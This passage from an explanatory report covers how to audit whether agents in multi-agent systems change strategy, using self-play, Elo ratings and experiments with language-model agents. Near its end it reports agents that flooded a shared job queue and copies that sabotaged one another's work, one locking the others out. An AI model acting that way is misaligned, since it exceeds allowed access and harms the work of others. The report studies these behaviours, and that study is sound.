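An outside limit can keep a total steady even when the agents' behavior changes. If a server accepts at most 1,000 requests a minute and the agents send between 1,200 and 3,000, a chart of accepted requests will be flat at 1,000. The changes in demand appear only in the record of rejected requests. Some group metrics cannot change, such as the average reward in a game whose rules make one player's gain equal to the other's loss.

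A controller keeps a total steady by adjusting something else. For instance, an operator's software might start extra agents whenever the number of completed jobs falls below a target. If each agent gradually became less productive, completed jobs would stay level while the number of agents rose from 100 to 150. The auditor should therefore chart what the controller changes as well as what it keeps constant. The total will start to fall when the controller can't add any more agents, perhaps because the budget allows no more than 150.

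### Tests that tell the causes apart

The cheapest test is to calculate the variance ratio from existing records. The others involve intervening, and an auditor should run them on a copy of the system where possible. This table gives the results to expect if only one cause is operating and the metric is a total, such as requests handled per day:

| Cause | Variance ratio | Remove a group of agents | Raise the capacity or limit | Push all agents the same way |
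|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | About 1 | Total falls by the group's contribution and stays there | No change | Total moves by the sum of the agents' responses |
| Compensation | Below 1 | Certain other groups grow and fill some or all of the gap | No change, unless the groups were competing for that capacity | Total moves, because no group is free to offset the others |
| Feedback | Usually below 1, but above 1 if agents overreact | Remaining agents bring the total back towards capacity | Total moves to the new capacity | Total moves, then returns |
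| Strategies with the same effect | No particular value | Total falls, but the average per agent stays the same | No change | Total may move by an amount that depends on the mix |
| Outside limit | Below 1 for accepted requests | No change while demand exceeds the limit | Total rises to the new limit or to the level of demand | An upward push shows only in rejected requests |

The auditor should calculate the variance ratio from what each agent contributes to the metric, not from the share of agents using each strategy. Shares always add up to 100 per cent, so a rise in one is always offset by a fall in others. Gonzalez and Loreau warn that a baseline made by shuffling each series independently can make compensation appear where there is none, and they cite a fisheries study that would have made this mistake. A simple alternative is to shift each agent's whole record by a different random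 number of days, which keeps its internal pattern but breaks any link with the other agents.

Removing a group is the best way to separate compensation and feedback from averaging, if the auditor waits long enough for the others to respond. Changing the capacity is less conclusive on its own. Under the random forecasting rules that Challet and colleagues described, about 69 of 100 people would go to the bar if its capacity rose from 60 to 70, which looks like feedback. But if 20 of the 100 people left town and the capacity stayed at 60, attendance would drop to about 48 and stay there, whereas agents that learned from attendance could bring it back up.

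To check whether two strategies have the same effect, the auditor can assign every agent strategy A in one run and strategy B in another. The runs should include unusual conditions, where strategies that otherwise seem equivalent are most likely to differ.

Exposing systems to the same shock can also reveal weaknesses that ordinary data would not. *Repeated pulse feeding induces functional stability in anaerobic digestion* compared two methane reactors with the same average output. One was fed in large pulses every two days, and its daily output varied much more than the other's. When the researchers briefly exposed both to high levels of ammonium and heavy loads of organic matter, the reactor with the more variable output coped better. This is only one pair of reactors, but an auditor who ranked them by how steady their daily output was would have chosen the more fragile one.

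## Testing agents that learn by playing one another

Many programs learn a game through self-play, which means training against copies or earlier versions of themselves. They are supposed to change strategy during training, so an auditor mainly wants to know whether the changes improve their play overall. Average reward often cannot show this, because the rules of many such games fix it in advance.

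### Why the average payoff stays at zero

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain always equals the other's loss. A game is symmetric if both players have the same options and payoffs. In a symmetric zero-sum game, if strategy i earns A(i, j) against strategy j, then j earns A(j, i) = −A(i, j) against i. Suppose the strategies' shares of the population are x₁, x₂ and so on, and everyone plays everyone. The average payoff is then the sum of xᵢxⱼA(i, j) over all i and j. Each pair of strategies appears in this sum twice, with opposite signs, so the average is zero whatever the shares are.

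In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win earns 1 point and a loss costs 1, and 60 per cent of the agents play rock:

| Strategy | Share of agents | Average payoff | Share × payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 60% | 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 | 0 |
| Paper | 20% | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Scissors | 20% | 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 | −0.08 |

Paper is doing best, so agents that learn from results will move towards it. Once paper is common, scissors will do best, and then rock. In a standard model of this process, the replicator dynamics, each strategy's share grows at a percentage rate equal to its payoff minus the population average. That average is zero whatever the mix, so rock grows at the rate (scissors − paper), paper at (rock − scissors) and scissors at (paper − rock), where the names stand for shares. These rates add up to zero, so the product of the shares stays at its starting value of 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2,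 or 0.024. The mix moves from 60 per cent rock to 60 per cent paper, then to 60 per cent scissors and back to 60 per cent rock.

Averaging the mix over time also hides the cycle. Rock's share ends each full cycle where it began, so its growth rate averages zero, which means that scissors and paper have the same average share. The same argument applies to the other two strategies, so each averages exactly one third. But the population is never evenly split, because the product of the shares stays at 0.024 and an even split would make it 0.037.

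### What Elo ratings leave out

Developers often use Elo ratings, which come from chess, to track progress in self-play. If player A's rating is D points above player B's, Elo predicts that A will score an average of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, where a win counts as 1. If one agent always plays rock, another always plays paper and a third always plays scissors, and each pair meets equally often, each agent wins half its games and all three get the same rating. Elo then predicts an even contest for every pair, although the same agent in each pair wins every game.

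The ratings are worse when some strategies are more common than others. In the population with 60 per cent rock, paper and scissors both mostly meet rock, so paper usually wins and scissors usually loses. Ratings that fit these results put paper about 158 points above rock and rock about 158 above scissors. Elo would then predict that paper beats scissors 86 per cent of the time, when it always loses. As the mix moves round the cycle, each strategy's rating rises and falls even though the strategy has not changed.

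### When average play settles but actual play does not

Similar behaviour occurs in many zero-sum games and under many learning rules. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, studied a family of rules called "Follow the Regularized Leader". A player keeps a running total, or score, of what each action would have earned against the opponent's play so far. The player then chooses the mix of actions with the highest average score after subtracting a penalty, which usually discourages relying on only a few actions. With one common penalty, each action's probability is proportional to e to the power of its score. This version is called multiplicative weights, and in continuous time it is the same as the replicator dynamics.

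A player's regret is how much more it would have earned, on average, if it had always used the single mix that was best in hindsight. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that under these rules regret at time *t* is at most a constant divided by *t*, whatever the opponent does. In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players have low regret, their time-averaged play is close to a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. For example, if each player's regret is at most 0.01, neither could gain more than 0.02 by switching from its average mix while the other kept its own.

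Actual play, however, returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often, from almost every starting point, if the game has an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions. The proof uses two facts. First, a certain quantity stays constant during learning, which keeps the differences between scores within bounds. In rock-paper-scissors, when both players start with the same mix, this means the product of the shares stays constant. Second, learning preserves volume, so a cloud of starting points, measured by the differences between scores, can change shape but cannot shrink to a point. Poincaré showed in 1890 that a bounded system that preserves volume keeps returning close to its earlier states.

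This result assumes continuous time, allows the two players to use different penalties, and extends to networks in which each pair of neighbours plays a zero-sum game. If no equilibrium includes every action, two players gradually drop the actions that appear in no equilibrium and keep moving among the rest. Play settles only if the game has a single equilibrium and each player uses one action in it.

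Real programs learn in separate steps, which can make play less stable. Bailey and Piliouras (2018) show in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* that multiplicative weights, when run in separate steps, moves away from an equilibrium that uses every action. *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (Cheung, 2018) reports that play with any fixed step size approaches the boundary, where at least one action has almost no chance of being chosen.

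Players' average strategies can still approach equilibrium while their current strategies move away from it. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* shows this for gradient descent, another common learning rule, with a fixed step size in games with two players and two strategies each. After a limited number of steps, at least one player is always playing a single action rather than a mix. The averages still converge because total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

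Some learning rules do settle, as Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) prove in *Last-Iterate Convergence* for an "optimistic" version of multiplicative weights, which uses the latest payoffs as a forecast of the next ones. An auditor therefore needs to know which learning rule the developers used, and whether they deploy the average of all versions or only the latest. An opponent who always plays paper earns 0.4 points a round against a version that plays 60 per cent rock, but no opponent can earn more than zero on average against a version drawn at random each round from a full cycle.

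### OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment

Strategies can also build on one another instead of repeating in a cycle. *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known example, an OpenAI experiment in which teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers played in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. At each moment, the hiders' team earned 1 point if all its members were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the opposite, so the two teams' rewards always added up to zero, apart from a penalty for leaving the play area.

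The agents went through up to six phases:

1. The seekers chased and the hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders built shelters from boxes and locked them in place.
3. After another 75 million, the seekers used ramps to climb into the shelters.
4. About 10 million games later, the hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there.
5. After 380 million games in total, the seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a box and "surfed" on it to the shelter.
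6. The hiders locked every box before building their shelter.

The researchers expected the fourth phase to be the last. More than 200 million games passed before box surfing appeared, so an auditor who declared the strategies stable halfway through that period would have been wrong.

Baker and colleagues warn that reward is an insufficient measure when agents learn by playing one another, because it can be unclear whether both sides are improving evenly or neither is improving. They consider Elo more reliable for checking whether agents are improving on earlier versions, but it doesn't show whether they are using a new strategy or an old one better. One team's reward can also mislead, as when the hiders' reward kept falling after they discovered the defence against box surfing, probably because small teams often lacked the time to lock every box.

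The researchers tracked the phases by measuring how far agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked. These measures are easy to collect, but someone has to know what to look for. Box surfing, the most surprising strategy, caused only a slight increase in box movement. The researchers also gave agents from each phase separate tests. The agents' memory improved during training, but their performance on tasks that involved moving objects was unrelated to their progress through the phases.

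### Slow learners and abandoned strategies

Some agents in a population may learn faster than others, and this can determine which strategies survive. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) simulated 2,500 agents playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent's strategy consists of two probabilities. Reciprocity, *p*, is the agent's chance of cooperating after the other player cooperates, and forgiveness, *q*, is its chance of cooperating after the other player defects. Tit-for-tat has *p* = 1 and *q* = 0. The simulations kept both probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999.

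An agent that cooperates gives up *c*, and the other player gains *b*. After each round of games, every agent adjusts its own *p* and *q* in the direction that most increases its payoff. If an agent cooperates more often, its opponent's rate of cooperation changes by that increase times the opponent's *p* − *q*. Cooperating more therefore raises an agent's payoff only if the opponent's *p* − *q* is greater than *c*/*b*, which was one half in the main simulations.

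When all agents learned at the same rate, the population ended up always defecting, with payoffs near zero. When learning rates varied around the same average, the population moved towards "generous tit-for-tat", which almost always returns cooperation and forgives about half of all defections. Payoffs were then close to the group's maximum.

At first, every agent's best response was to lower both *p* and *q*, and the fast learners soon did. By the time the slow learners had changed much, most of their opponents were defectors. Against a population that always defects, forgiveness (*q*) lowers an agent's score but reciprocity (*p*) hardly affects it, so *q* falls 999 times as fast as *p*. Some slow learners therefore stopped forgiving but stayed highly reciprocal, and their presence later made cooperation worthwhile for the others.

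To check this explanation, Wolfe and Plotkin changed the learning rates after forgiveness had collapsed. A population that had started with varied rates still reached cooperation when they gave every agent the same, sufficiently low rate, and one that had started with equal rates still ended in defection when they introduced variation. By that stage, the distribution of reciprocity mattered more than the learning rates.

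Payoffs eventually differ greatly between the two populations, but they would give little early warning. By the paper's formula, two agents with *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.001 cooperate in only about 1 per cent of rounds, so they earn almost as little as two defectors. The share of defectors could also mislead an auditor. When forgiveness collapsed, the population that would later cooperate had more agents that always defected than the other population. It also had more highly reciprocal agents, which an auditor would see only by looking at the whole distribution.

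These results come from simulations and from proofs about parts of the process. Cooperation also depended on the ratio of benefit to cost, and small populations had mixed outcomes. Adding a little random noise to equal learning rates had an effect on cooperation similar to that of varied rates. Even so, an auditor should ask whether agents learn at different speeds, because removing the slowest learners might look like a harmless improvement but could discard strategies the group will need later.

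### Tracking each agent's parameters

An auditor with access to the agents' internal parameters can check directly whether learning has settled. In *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2026) recorded these parameters during training and calculated several measures of stability. The table compares the prisoner's dilemma with Matching Pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The agents were small neural networks, and the figures are averages over eight training runs.

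| Measure | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching Pennies |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the parameters (size of their covariance matrix) | 0.10 | 2.35 |
| Rate at which nearly identical states move apart (Lyapunov exponent) | About 0 | 0.039 |
| Dimension of the path (0 for a point, 1 for a loop) | 0.44 | 1.15 |

Rudd-Jones and colleagues conclude that the agents settled in the prisoner's dilemma and cycled in Matching Pennies. The contrast between the two games is convincing, but the individual numbers are harder to interpret. By the paper's criteria, a positive Lyapunov exponent is evidence of chaos rather than a regular cycle, and 0.44 is some way from the zero expected of a fixed point. Noise during training could explain both discrepancies.

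They also used recurrence plots, which mark every pair of times when the agents' parameters were nearly the same. Regularly spaced diagonal lines indicate a cycle. These plots need no strategy labels and stay two-dimensional however many parameters there are, but comparing every pair of times takes a lot of computation for long runs.

Whether the agents settle can depend on the training settings. In Matching Pennies, they reached a fixed point if they stopped taking random exploratory actions by the end of training, but cycled if they kept exploring a little. An auditor should record the exploration setting, because an operator could make the agents look stable by switching off exploration.

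The experiments had only two or three agents, and the researchers acknowledge that analysing very large systems would take a lot of resources. An agent's parameters, like its settings, can change without affecting its behaviour, for instance if training adds the same amount to every action's estimated value. The auditor therefore still needs to test how the agents play.

### Playing each version against earlier ones

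In 1995 Cliff and Miller, who were evolving simulated pursuers and evaders, proposed testing the current generation against its opponents' ancestors. An auditor can do the same if the developers save versions of the agents during training. The saved versions must not learn during the test, or the results will apply to agents that differ from the ones under audit.

Here is an example with three versions of one program. Each figure is how often the version in that row beats the version in that column:

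| | Against version 1 | Against version 2 | Against version 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Version 1** | – | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |
| **Version 2** | 70% | – | 30% | 50% |
| **Version 3** | 45% | 70% | – | 57.5% |

Each new version beats its predecessor 70 per cent of the time, and the average rises steadily, but version 3 loses to version 1 more often than it wins. A developer who tested each version only against the previous one would miss this and report continuous progress.

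Testing more versions against one another helps to distinguish steady improvement from stagnation and cycling. If the program keeps improving, later versions beat all earlier ones. If it has stopped improving, recent versions are evenly matched. If its strategies cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, the newest version beats versions less than about half a cycle old and loses to older ones, up to a full cycle old. An auditor whose oldest saved version is only a quarter of a cycle old would see only wins and mistake the cycle for progress.

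Version 3's 45 per cent would be two standard errors below an even result after 400 games and about three after 1,000. The number of games needed rises quickly with the number of versions. A full table of 100 versions has 4,950 pairs, so playing 1,000 games per pair would take almost 5 million games. Even if all the versions were equally good, more than 200 pairs would differ from 50 per cent by over two standard errors by chance. Testing the newest version only against those 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 versions back takes 7,000 games, but it can miss a weakness that appears only against the versions in between. In a game with different roles, such as hide-and-seek, the auditor needs to test every saved hider against every saved seeker.

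The full table of results is worth keeping because averages don't show how each algorithm does against each opponent. Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown (2008), in *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, tested 11 algorithms against one another and themselves in 600 two-player games. Q-learning, a simple method that ignores the opponent's strategy, had the highest average reward, 0.714 on a scale from 0 to 1. A more complex algorithm called RVσ(t) averaged 0.710. But the best choice against RVσ(t) was a third algorithm, which picks its favourite equilibrium and plays its part in it forever. Running each of the 72,600 matches once took about a third of a year of processor time and produced 143 gigabytes of data.

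Playing a program against its earlier versions tests it only against strategies that appeared in training. A program may beat all its ancestors and still lose to a simple strategy that none of them used, so the auditor should add outside opponents. The table of win rates can also miss a change of strategy that leaves every rate the same.

### Measuring the cyclic part

Elo ratings fitted to the three-version table rise by about 35 points with each version. They predict that version 3 will beat version 1 in 60 per cent of games, but it actually wins 45 per cent. In 2018, Balduzzi and colleagues showed how to separate a table of results into a part that ratings can explain and a cyclic part that they cannot.

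The calculation uses log-odds, ln(*w*/(1 − *w*)), where *w* is the win rate. If Elo were exactly right, every log-odds figure would be proportional to a difference between two ratings. The differences would then add up to zero around any loop, because the loop ends at the rating where it began. In this example:

- version 2 against version 1 gives ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85
- version 3 against version 2 gives ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85
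- version 1 against version 3 gives ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20

The sum is 1.90, so the cyclic part is a third of this, or 0.63, for each pair. Subtracting it leaves 0.22, 0.22 and −0.43, which add up to zero apart from rounding and correspond to steadily rising ratings. The cyclic part accounts for about four-fifths of the sum of squared differences in the table.

For a larger table, the auditor can rate each version by its average log-odds against all versions, counting 0 for itself, and then subtract the rating differences from the table. The remainder is the cyclic part. This takes almost no computing once the games are finished, but it needs a result for every pair. Chance also inflates the remainder. With 1,000 games per pair, the sum in this example would have a standard deviation of about 0.12, so 1.90 is far too large to be chance, but with 20 games per pair the standard deviation would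 be about 0.8. Log-odds are infinite when one side wins every game, as in rock-paper-scissors, but adding half a win and half a loss to each pair's results avoids this.

A large cyclic part shows that the versions beat one another in a circle, but it doesn't show that training returns to old strategies. For example, the table for three players that never change, one always playing rock, one paper and one scissors, would be entirely cyclic. To find out whether the program returns to old strategies, the auditor has to look at the order in which the versions appeared and compare how they play.

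### Comparing the two halves of a run

An auditor who has only a record of play can still check whether play was stable by comparing the record's first and second halves. Zawadzki and colleagues let each pair of algorithms play 90,000 rounds to settle in and recorded the next 10,000. They counted a run as stable if each combination of the two players' actions made up nearly the same share of rounds in both halves of the record, with a difference of no more than 0.02.

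They then tried the method on algorithms whose strategies never change. It wrongly classed 0.5 to 8 per cent of those runs as unstable, depending on the pairing. The least stable learning algorithm, GIGA-WoLF, failed the test in 13 per cent of its runs, so a considerable share of those failures could be false alarms.

The threshold of 0.02 suits only records of about this length. If an agent chooses between two actions by flipping a fair coin, the share of either action will differ by more than 0.02 between two halves of 5,000 rounds each about 5 per cent of the time. With 500 rounds in each half, this will happen more than half the time. Auditors should set their own threshold by running agents with fixed strategies for the same number of rounds.

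The test is easy to run, but it can miss fast cycles. A player that cycles from mostly rock to mostly paper to mostly scissors every 100 rounds will have the same proportions in both halves of a 10,000-round record. The switch rate may not reveal the cycle either, because the mix hardly changes from one round to the next. Comparing windows of 25 rounds would expose it if the auditor combines the results from many cycles. A single window is too short to measure the mix accurately.

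## How often language-model agents change behaviour in groups

In published experiments, language-model agents often change their actions, in some games nearly every round. Few researchers checked whether the rule behind those actions changed too, and the experiments do not give a typical rate at which agents change strategy. Behaviour changed most clearly when agents met others that acted differently, and in those cases the group metric usually changed too.

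### A steady average on Moltbook

Moltbook is a Reddit-style forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) analysed 290,251 posts made by 38,830 accounts between its launch and 8 February. They converted each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then averaged the lists for each day. They compared the daily averages using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. After the first few days, the similarity between daily averages was close to 1, although individual posts remained very different from one another and words and phrases kept entering and leaving use.

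This looks like the forest in Arthur's comparison, but the number of posts could produce a steady average by itself. Suppose posts come from a mixture of subjects that never changes, and two posts picked at random have an average similarity of *c*. With *N* posts a day, the similarity between two daily averages will be about:

*c*/(*c* + (1 − *c*)/*N*)

If *c* is 0.05, this gives 0.51 with 20 posts a day and 0.999 with 20,000. Moltbook's comment network grew from 19 agents on 28 January to more than 23,000 a week later, so growth alone could make the averages appear to settle. The result does rule out that much of the forum turned to a new subject, because that would still have moved the average.

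The turnover of phrases is also hard to interpret. Li and colleagues counted a phrase as born on the day it first appeared and dead on the day after it last appeared, provided it appeared at least twice. A phrase that agents use at a constant but very low rate might appear on 31 January and 5 February, and count as one birth and one death. In a 12-day record, births and deaths would continue even if the rate at which agents used each phrase had not changed. Shuffling the posts among the days and recounting would give a baseline, but the paper does not include one.

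Some new phrases probably came from new authors. In a 15-day sample of Moltbook posts, *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found that only 13.1 per cent of authors were active every day.

The evidence suggests that individual agents do not change strategy. Li and colleagues compared the first and second halves of each agent's posts, for agents with at least ten posts. The differences were modest, did not go in the same direction across agents, and were smaller for more active agents. Some of the difference is also noise, because an average of as few as five posts is unreliable.

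The agents also did not seem to learn from how popular their posts were. Their next ten posts moved no closer to their most popular recent posts than to their least popular ones, and the result was almost the same when the researchers shuffled the popularity scores. Commenting on a post also did not make an agent's later posts more similar to that post.

The set of most influential accounts changed from day to day, while the share of influence held by the top few stayed low after the first days. This is turnover in who holds the top positions, and chance alone will often cause it when influence is spread so evenly.

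On Moltbook, the outcome stayed level while the phrases and the active accounts changed, but there is little sign that individual agents changed strategy. An agent could take up new subjects while following a fixed rule, such as "comment on today's news".

### Human influence on Moltbook accounts

Li and colleagues say Moltbook has no human users in the loop, but other researchers dispute this. *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz's account of the forum's exposed database, reports that 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents and that humans could post while posing as agents. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners also write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An owner can therefore change an agent's strategy by editing those files, without any influence from other agents.

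Estimates vary widely on how many accounts people were steering. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) bases its estimate on the timing of posts. The software behind most agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so regular posting suggests that an agent is running by itself. For each of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the mean gap. Li classed the 15.3 per cent of accounts with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8 per cent with a ratio above 1 as human-influenced. The rest were ambiguous.

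The 15.3 per cent figure is probably too low, because even an autonomous agent can miss the 0.5 threshold. An agent that posts at random on a fraction *p* of its wake-ups has a ratio of √(1 − *p*), which is 0.71 if it posts half the time. It would have to post on more than three-quarters of its wake-ups to fall below 0.5. The higher threshold of 1 is easier to defend because such an agent would not usually exceed it, although technical faults can also make posting irregular. After a 44-hour shutdown forced owners to reconnect their agents, irregular accounts returned first, which supports the method. However, timing was not significantly associated with promotional language or other signs of human involvement in the posts.

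*When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) estimates from posting patterns and profile statements that people steered 15 to 20 per cent of active posters. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers 175,036 agents over 61 days, concludes that its data are not enough to separate autonomous accounts from those that people direct or operate.

A few accounts can also dominate a forum average. Ning Li found that four accounts wrote 32 per cent of all comments on Moltbook, until the platform intervened and their share of activity fell to 0.5 per cent. Of the agents first classed as autonomous, 75.4 per cent later disappeared from the record, so even a panel of known agents would soon have lost most of its members. Moltbook is therefore a poor source for estimating how often agents change strategy by themselves.

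### Agents that change their answer almost every round

Laboratory games avoid the problem of hidden human operators. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) studied a game in which groups of 2 to 17 players tried to make their numbers add up to a hidden target. Each player submitted one number per round, and players could not communicate. After each round they learned whether the total was too high or too low and, in half the games, by how much. A game ended when the group hit the target or after 15 rounds. The researchers tested DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3, and compared them with people who had played the same game in an earlier experiment.

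Models often did worse than people, but DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus came close when players knew the size of the error:

| Players in group | Games solved by people | Games solved by DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | People who kept one number for a whole game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 98% | 100% | 4% |
| 4–7 | 64% | 72% | 12% |
| 10–17 | 50% | 45% | 19% |

No agent of any model kept the same number for a whole game. In many groups, nearly all the agents changed their numbers at the start, and most were still changing them near the end. As the total approached the target, people increasingly left their numbers unchanged, especially in larger groups, so the remaining players had fewer changing numbers to coordinate with. The success rates in the table do not show this difference.

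The switching does not show that the agents changed strategy. Suppose three players each choose 25 and the target total is 90, so they are 15 too low. If each player adds a third of the gap, they hit the target at once. If each adds the whole gap, the total becomes 120, which is 30 too high, and applying the same rule again leaves them 60 too low. In the second case, the players change their numbers every round because they keep following the same bad rule. The frequent switching by the small models that Lorè and colleagues tested may have a similar explanation.

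On average, groups of agents corrected 139 per cent of the gap, while groups of people corrected 77 per cent. With a constant correction of 139 per cent, swings would still settle, because they only stop settling at 200 per cent. Average overcorrection therefore cannot explain all the failures, and some groups must have overcorrected much more or reacted inconsistently.

People also improved with practice, needing about 0.6 fewer rounds with each successive game in which they knew the size of the error. Most models showed no clear improvement, which is consistent with their keeping the same approach throughout but does not prove that they did.

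Training can change the switch rate. Maini and colleagues rewarded a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 for keeping its number and giving a coherent reason, and its chance of doing so rose from near 0 to near 100 per cent. Groups often solved the most games partway through this training, between constant switching and complete stability.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) also suggests that models keep one approach for a whole game. It tested Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes in a game where players decide how much to pay into a common fund. People's contributions fell over time, while the models' stayed flat or rose. The paper uses level-k theory, in which a level-1 player responds to opponents who do not think strategically, a level-2 player responds to level-1 players, and so on. It proposes that a model's size sets its level, which stays fixed from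 round to round. If so, flat contributions in this game could come from agents that are not changing their strategies.

In a newer experiment, *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), researchers ask a model at the start, middle and end of a six-player game which of two whole-game strategies would earn more on average. They ask in calls kept separate from the game, so the questions cannot influence later play. An auditor could use the same technique to check whether an agent's assessment of a strategy has changed, although the agent may not act on its answer.

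### Similar cooperation from different individuals

Experiments with agents can compare two populations under exactly the same conditions, which ecological data rarely allow. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used language models to repeat a large prisoner's dilemma experiment originally run with humans. In one version, 625 agents on a grid each played against four neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 points each, a defector earned 10 against a cooperator, and all other payoffs were zero.

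In both populations, average cooperation fell at first and then levelled off. They are similar partly because the researchers tried nine open models and chose the one whose average was closest to the human data, a version of Llama 4. Even so, agents on the grid cooperated 29.1 per cent of the time, compared with 36.8 per cent for people.

People on the grid varied much more than agents in how often they cooperated. The standard deviation of each individual's share of cooperative rounds was 17 percentage points among people and 7 among agents. If identical agents each cooperated at random 29.1 per cent of the time for 50 rounds, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 6.4 points. The agents may therefore have been almost interchangeable, whereas the variation among people clearly reflected individual differences.

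On a second network, where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours, the agents' standard deviation was 14.8 points, close to the human figure of 15.8. This is probably because agents with different numbers of neighbours faced different situations, so even identical agents would have acted differently.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also estimated how a player's chance of cooperating depended on what its neighbours had just done. Among players on the grid who had cooperated in the previous round, the chance of cooperating typically differed between agents and people by about 40 percentage points. Among those who had defected, agents responded to their neighbours' behaviour in the opposite direction from people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random narrowed the gap among previous cooperators to about 26 points.

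Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues compared two populations, and their results are good evidence that populations with different strategies can have similar averages. They did not measure whether any agent changed its rule during the game, so the results are not evidence of turnover.

### Markets with one model and with several

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 language models in a simulated market with six agents and 50 periods. Each agent forecasts the price of an asset and earns more the more accurate it is. The price in each period is:

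(average forecast for the next period + 3)/1.05

The 3 is the dividend, and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5 per cent. If the average forecast is 60, the price is also 60, which is the asset's fundamental value. The price depends only on the average forecast, so it doesn't show how much the agents disagree. If all agents forecast a price of 100, the price rises to about 98, which makes an optimistic forecast nearly correct and can start a bubble.

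Markets in which all six agents used the same model were usually consistent from run to run. Four models produced a bubble every time, which the researchers defined as a price above 300 for at least three periods in a row. Ten never did, and Qwen3-32B did in 40 per cent of runs. Agents using the same model still made different forecasts, except those using Gemini-3-Flash, which always forecast 60. The consistency is less certain for the models with only six runs, since a market that forms bubbles a third of the time has about a 9 per cent chance of forming none in six runs.

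The researchers then put six different models in one market and ran it 50 times. Two of the models always formed bubbles in their own markets and four never did. The mixed market formed a bubble in 26 runs, stayed calm in 15 and was volatile without a bubble in 9. Of the 26 runs with bubbles, 6 were relatively calm in the first half. An auditor who tested each model separately, or watched one mixed market for 25 periods, could have reached the wrong conclusion.

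Some agents changed how they made forecasts. Among copies of themselves, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash forecast 60 or close to it. When Saxena and colleagues put a single agent of either model in a market with five Qwen3-14B agents, which follow price trends, it started at 60 and then followed the trend. Gemini-3-Flash did this partly by predicting the other agents' forecasts, and earned an average of 535.5 points a period, compared with 320.1 for GPT-5 Mini. Gemini-3-Flash also made bubbles shorter and sharper, while GPT-5 Mini slowed their growth.

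Of these experiments, this one has the clearest record of agents changing their forecasting rule, because they explained each forecast in writing. Even so, an auditor could describe both models as having one strategy, "forecast 60 unless the price moves away from it". The change also happened while the price was moving sharply, so the price chart would not have hidden it. The flat price chart from a market of identical agents could mislead, because it would not show how those agents behave among trend-followers.

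Both models could identify the published experiment behind the simulation, so prior knowledge may have influenced them. Gemini-3-Flash sometimes referred to the price formula, which was not in its instructions.

### Agents that all make the same choice

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with more recent models, in which copies often acted alike. In one, 30 agents began building a computer game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. At least 35 per cent of all possible pairs of agents therefore chose the same name from an almost unlimited range. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, all the agents settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which lowered their total reward.

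When agents are this similar, changes in their behaviour mostly don't cancel out in the group average. The group metric is therefore more likely to reveal a change, but the change may be abrupt. When agents had to share a job queue with limited capacity, they flooded it with automated requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents will have different histories and use different companies' models.

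Models with similar scores on a metric can still behave differently. In the game-building experiment, teams of 10 to 80 agents worked for 12 hours, and Anthropic measured what fraction of their proposed code changes entered the final program. In large teams, this fraction was low for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 and much higher for newer models. Agents using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview achieved the higher fraction mainly by keeping to their own files, while those using Sonnet 5 worked on the same files as each other.

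Anthropic also observed agents changing their behaviour during a conflict. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, without initially knowing about the others. In runs with every model tested, agents soon began sabotaging one another's work. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of 120 runs ended in a truce, but in some of these one agent first locked the others out and later undid the lockout. A record of final outcomes would list such a run only as a truce.

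### Cheating that spreads between agents

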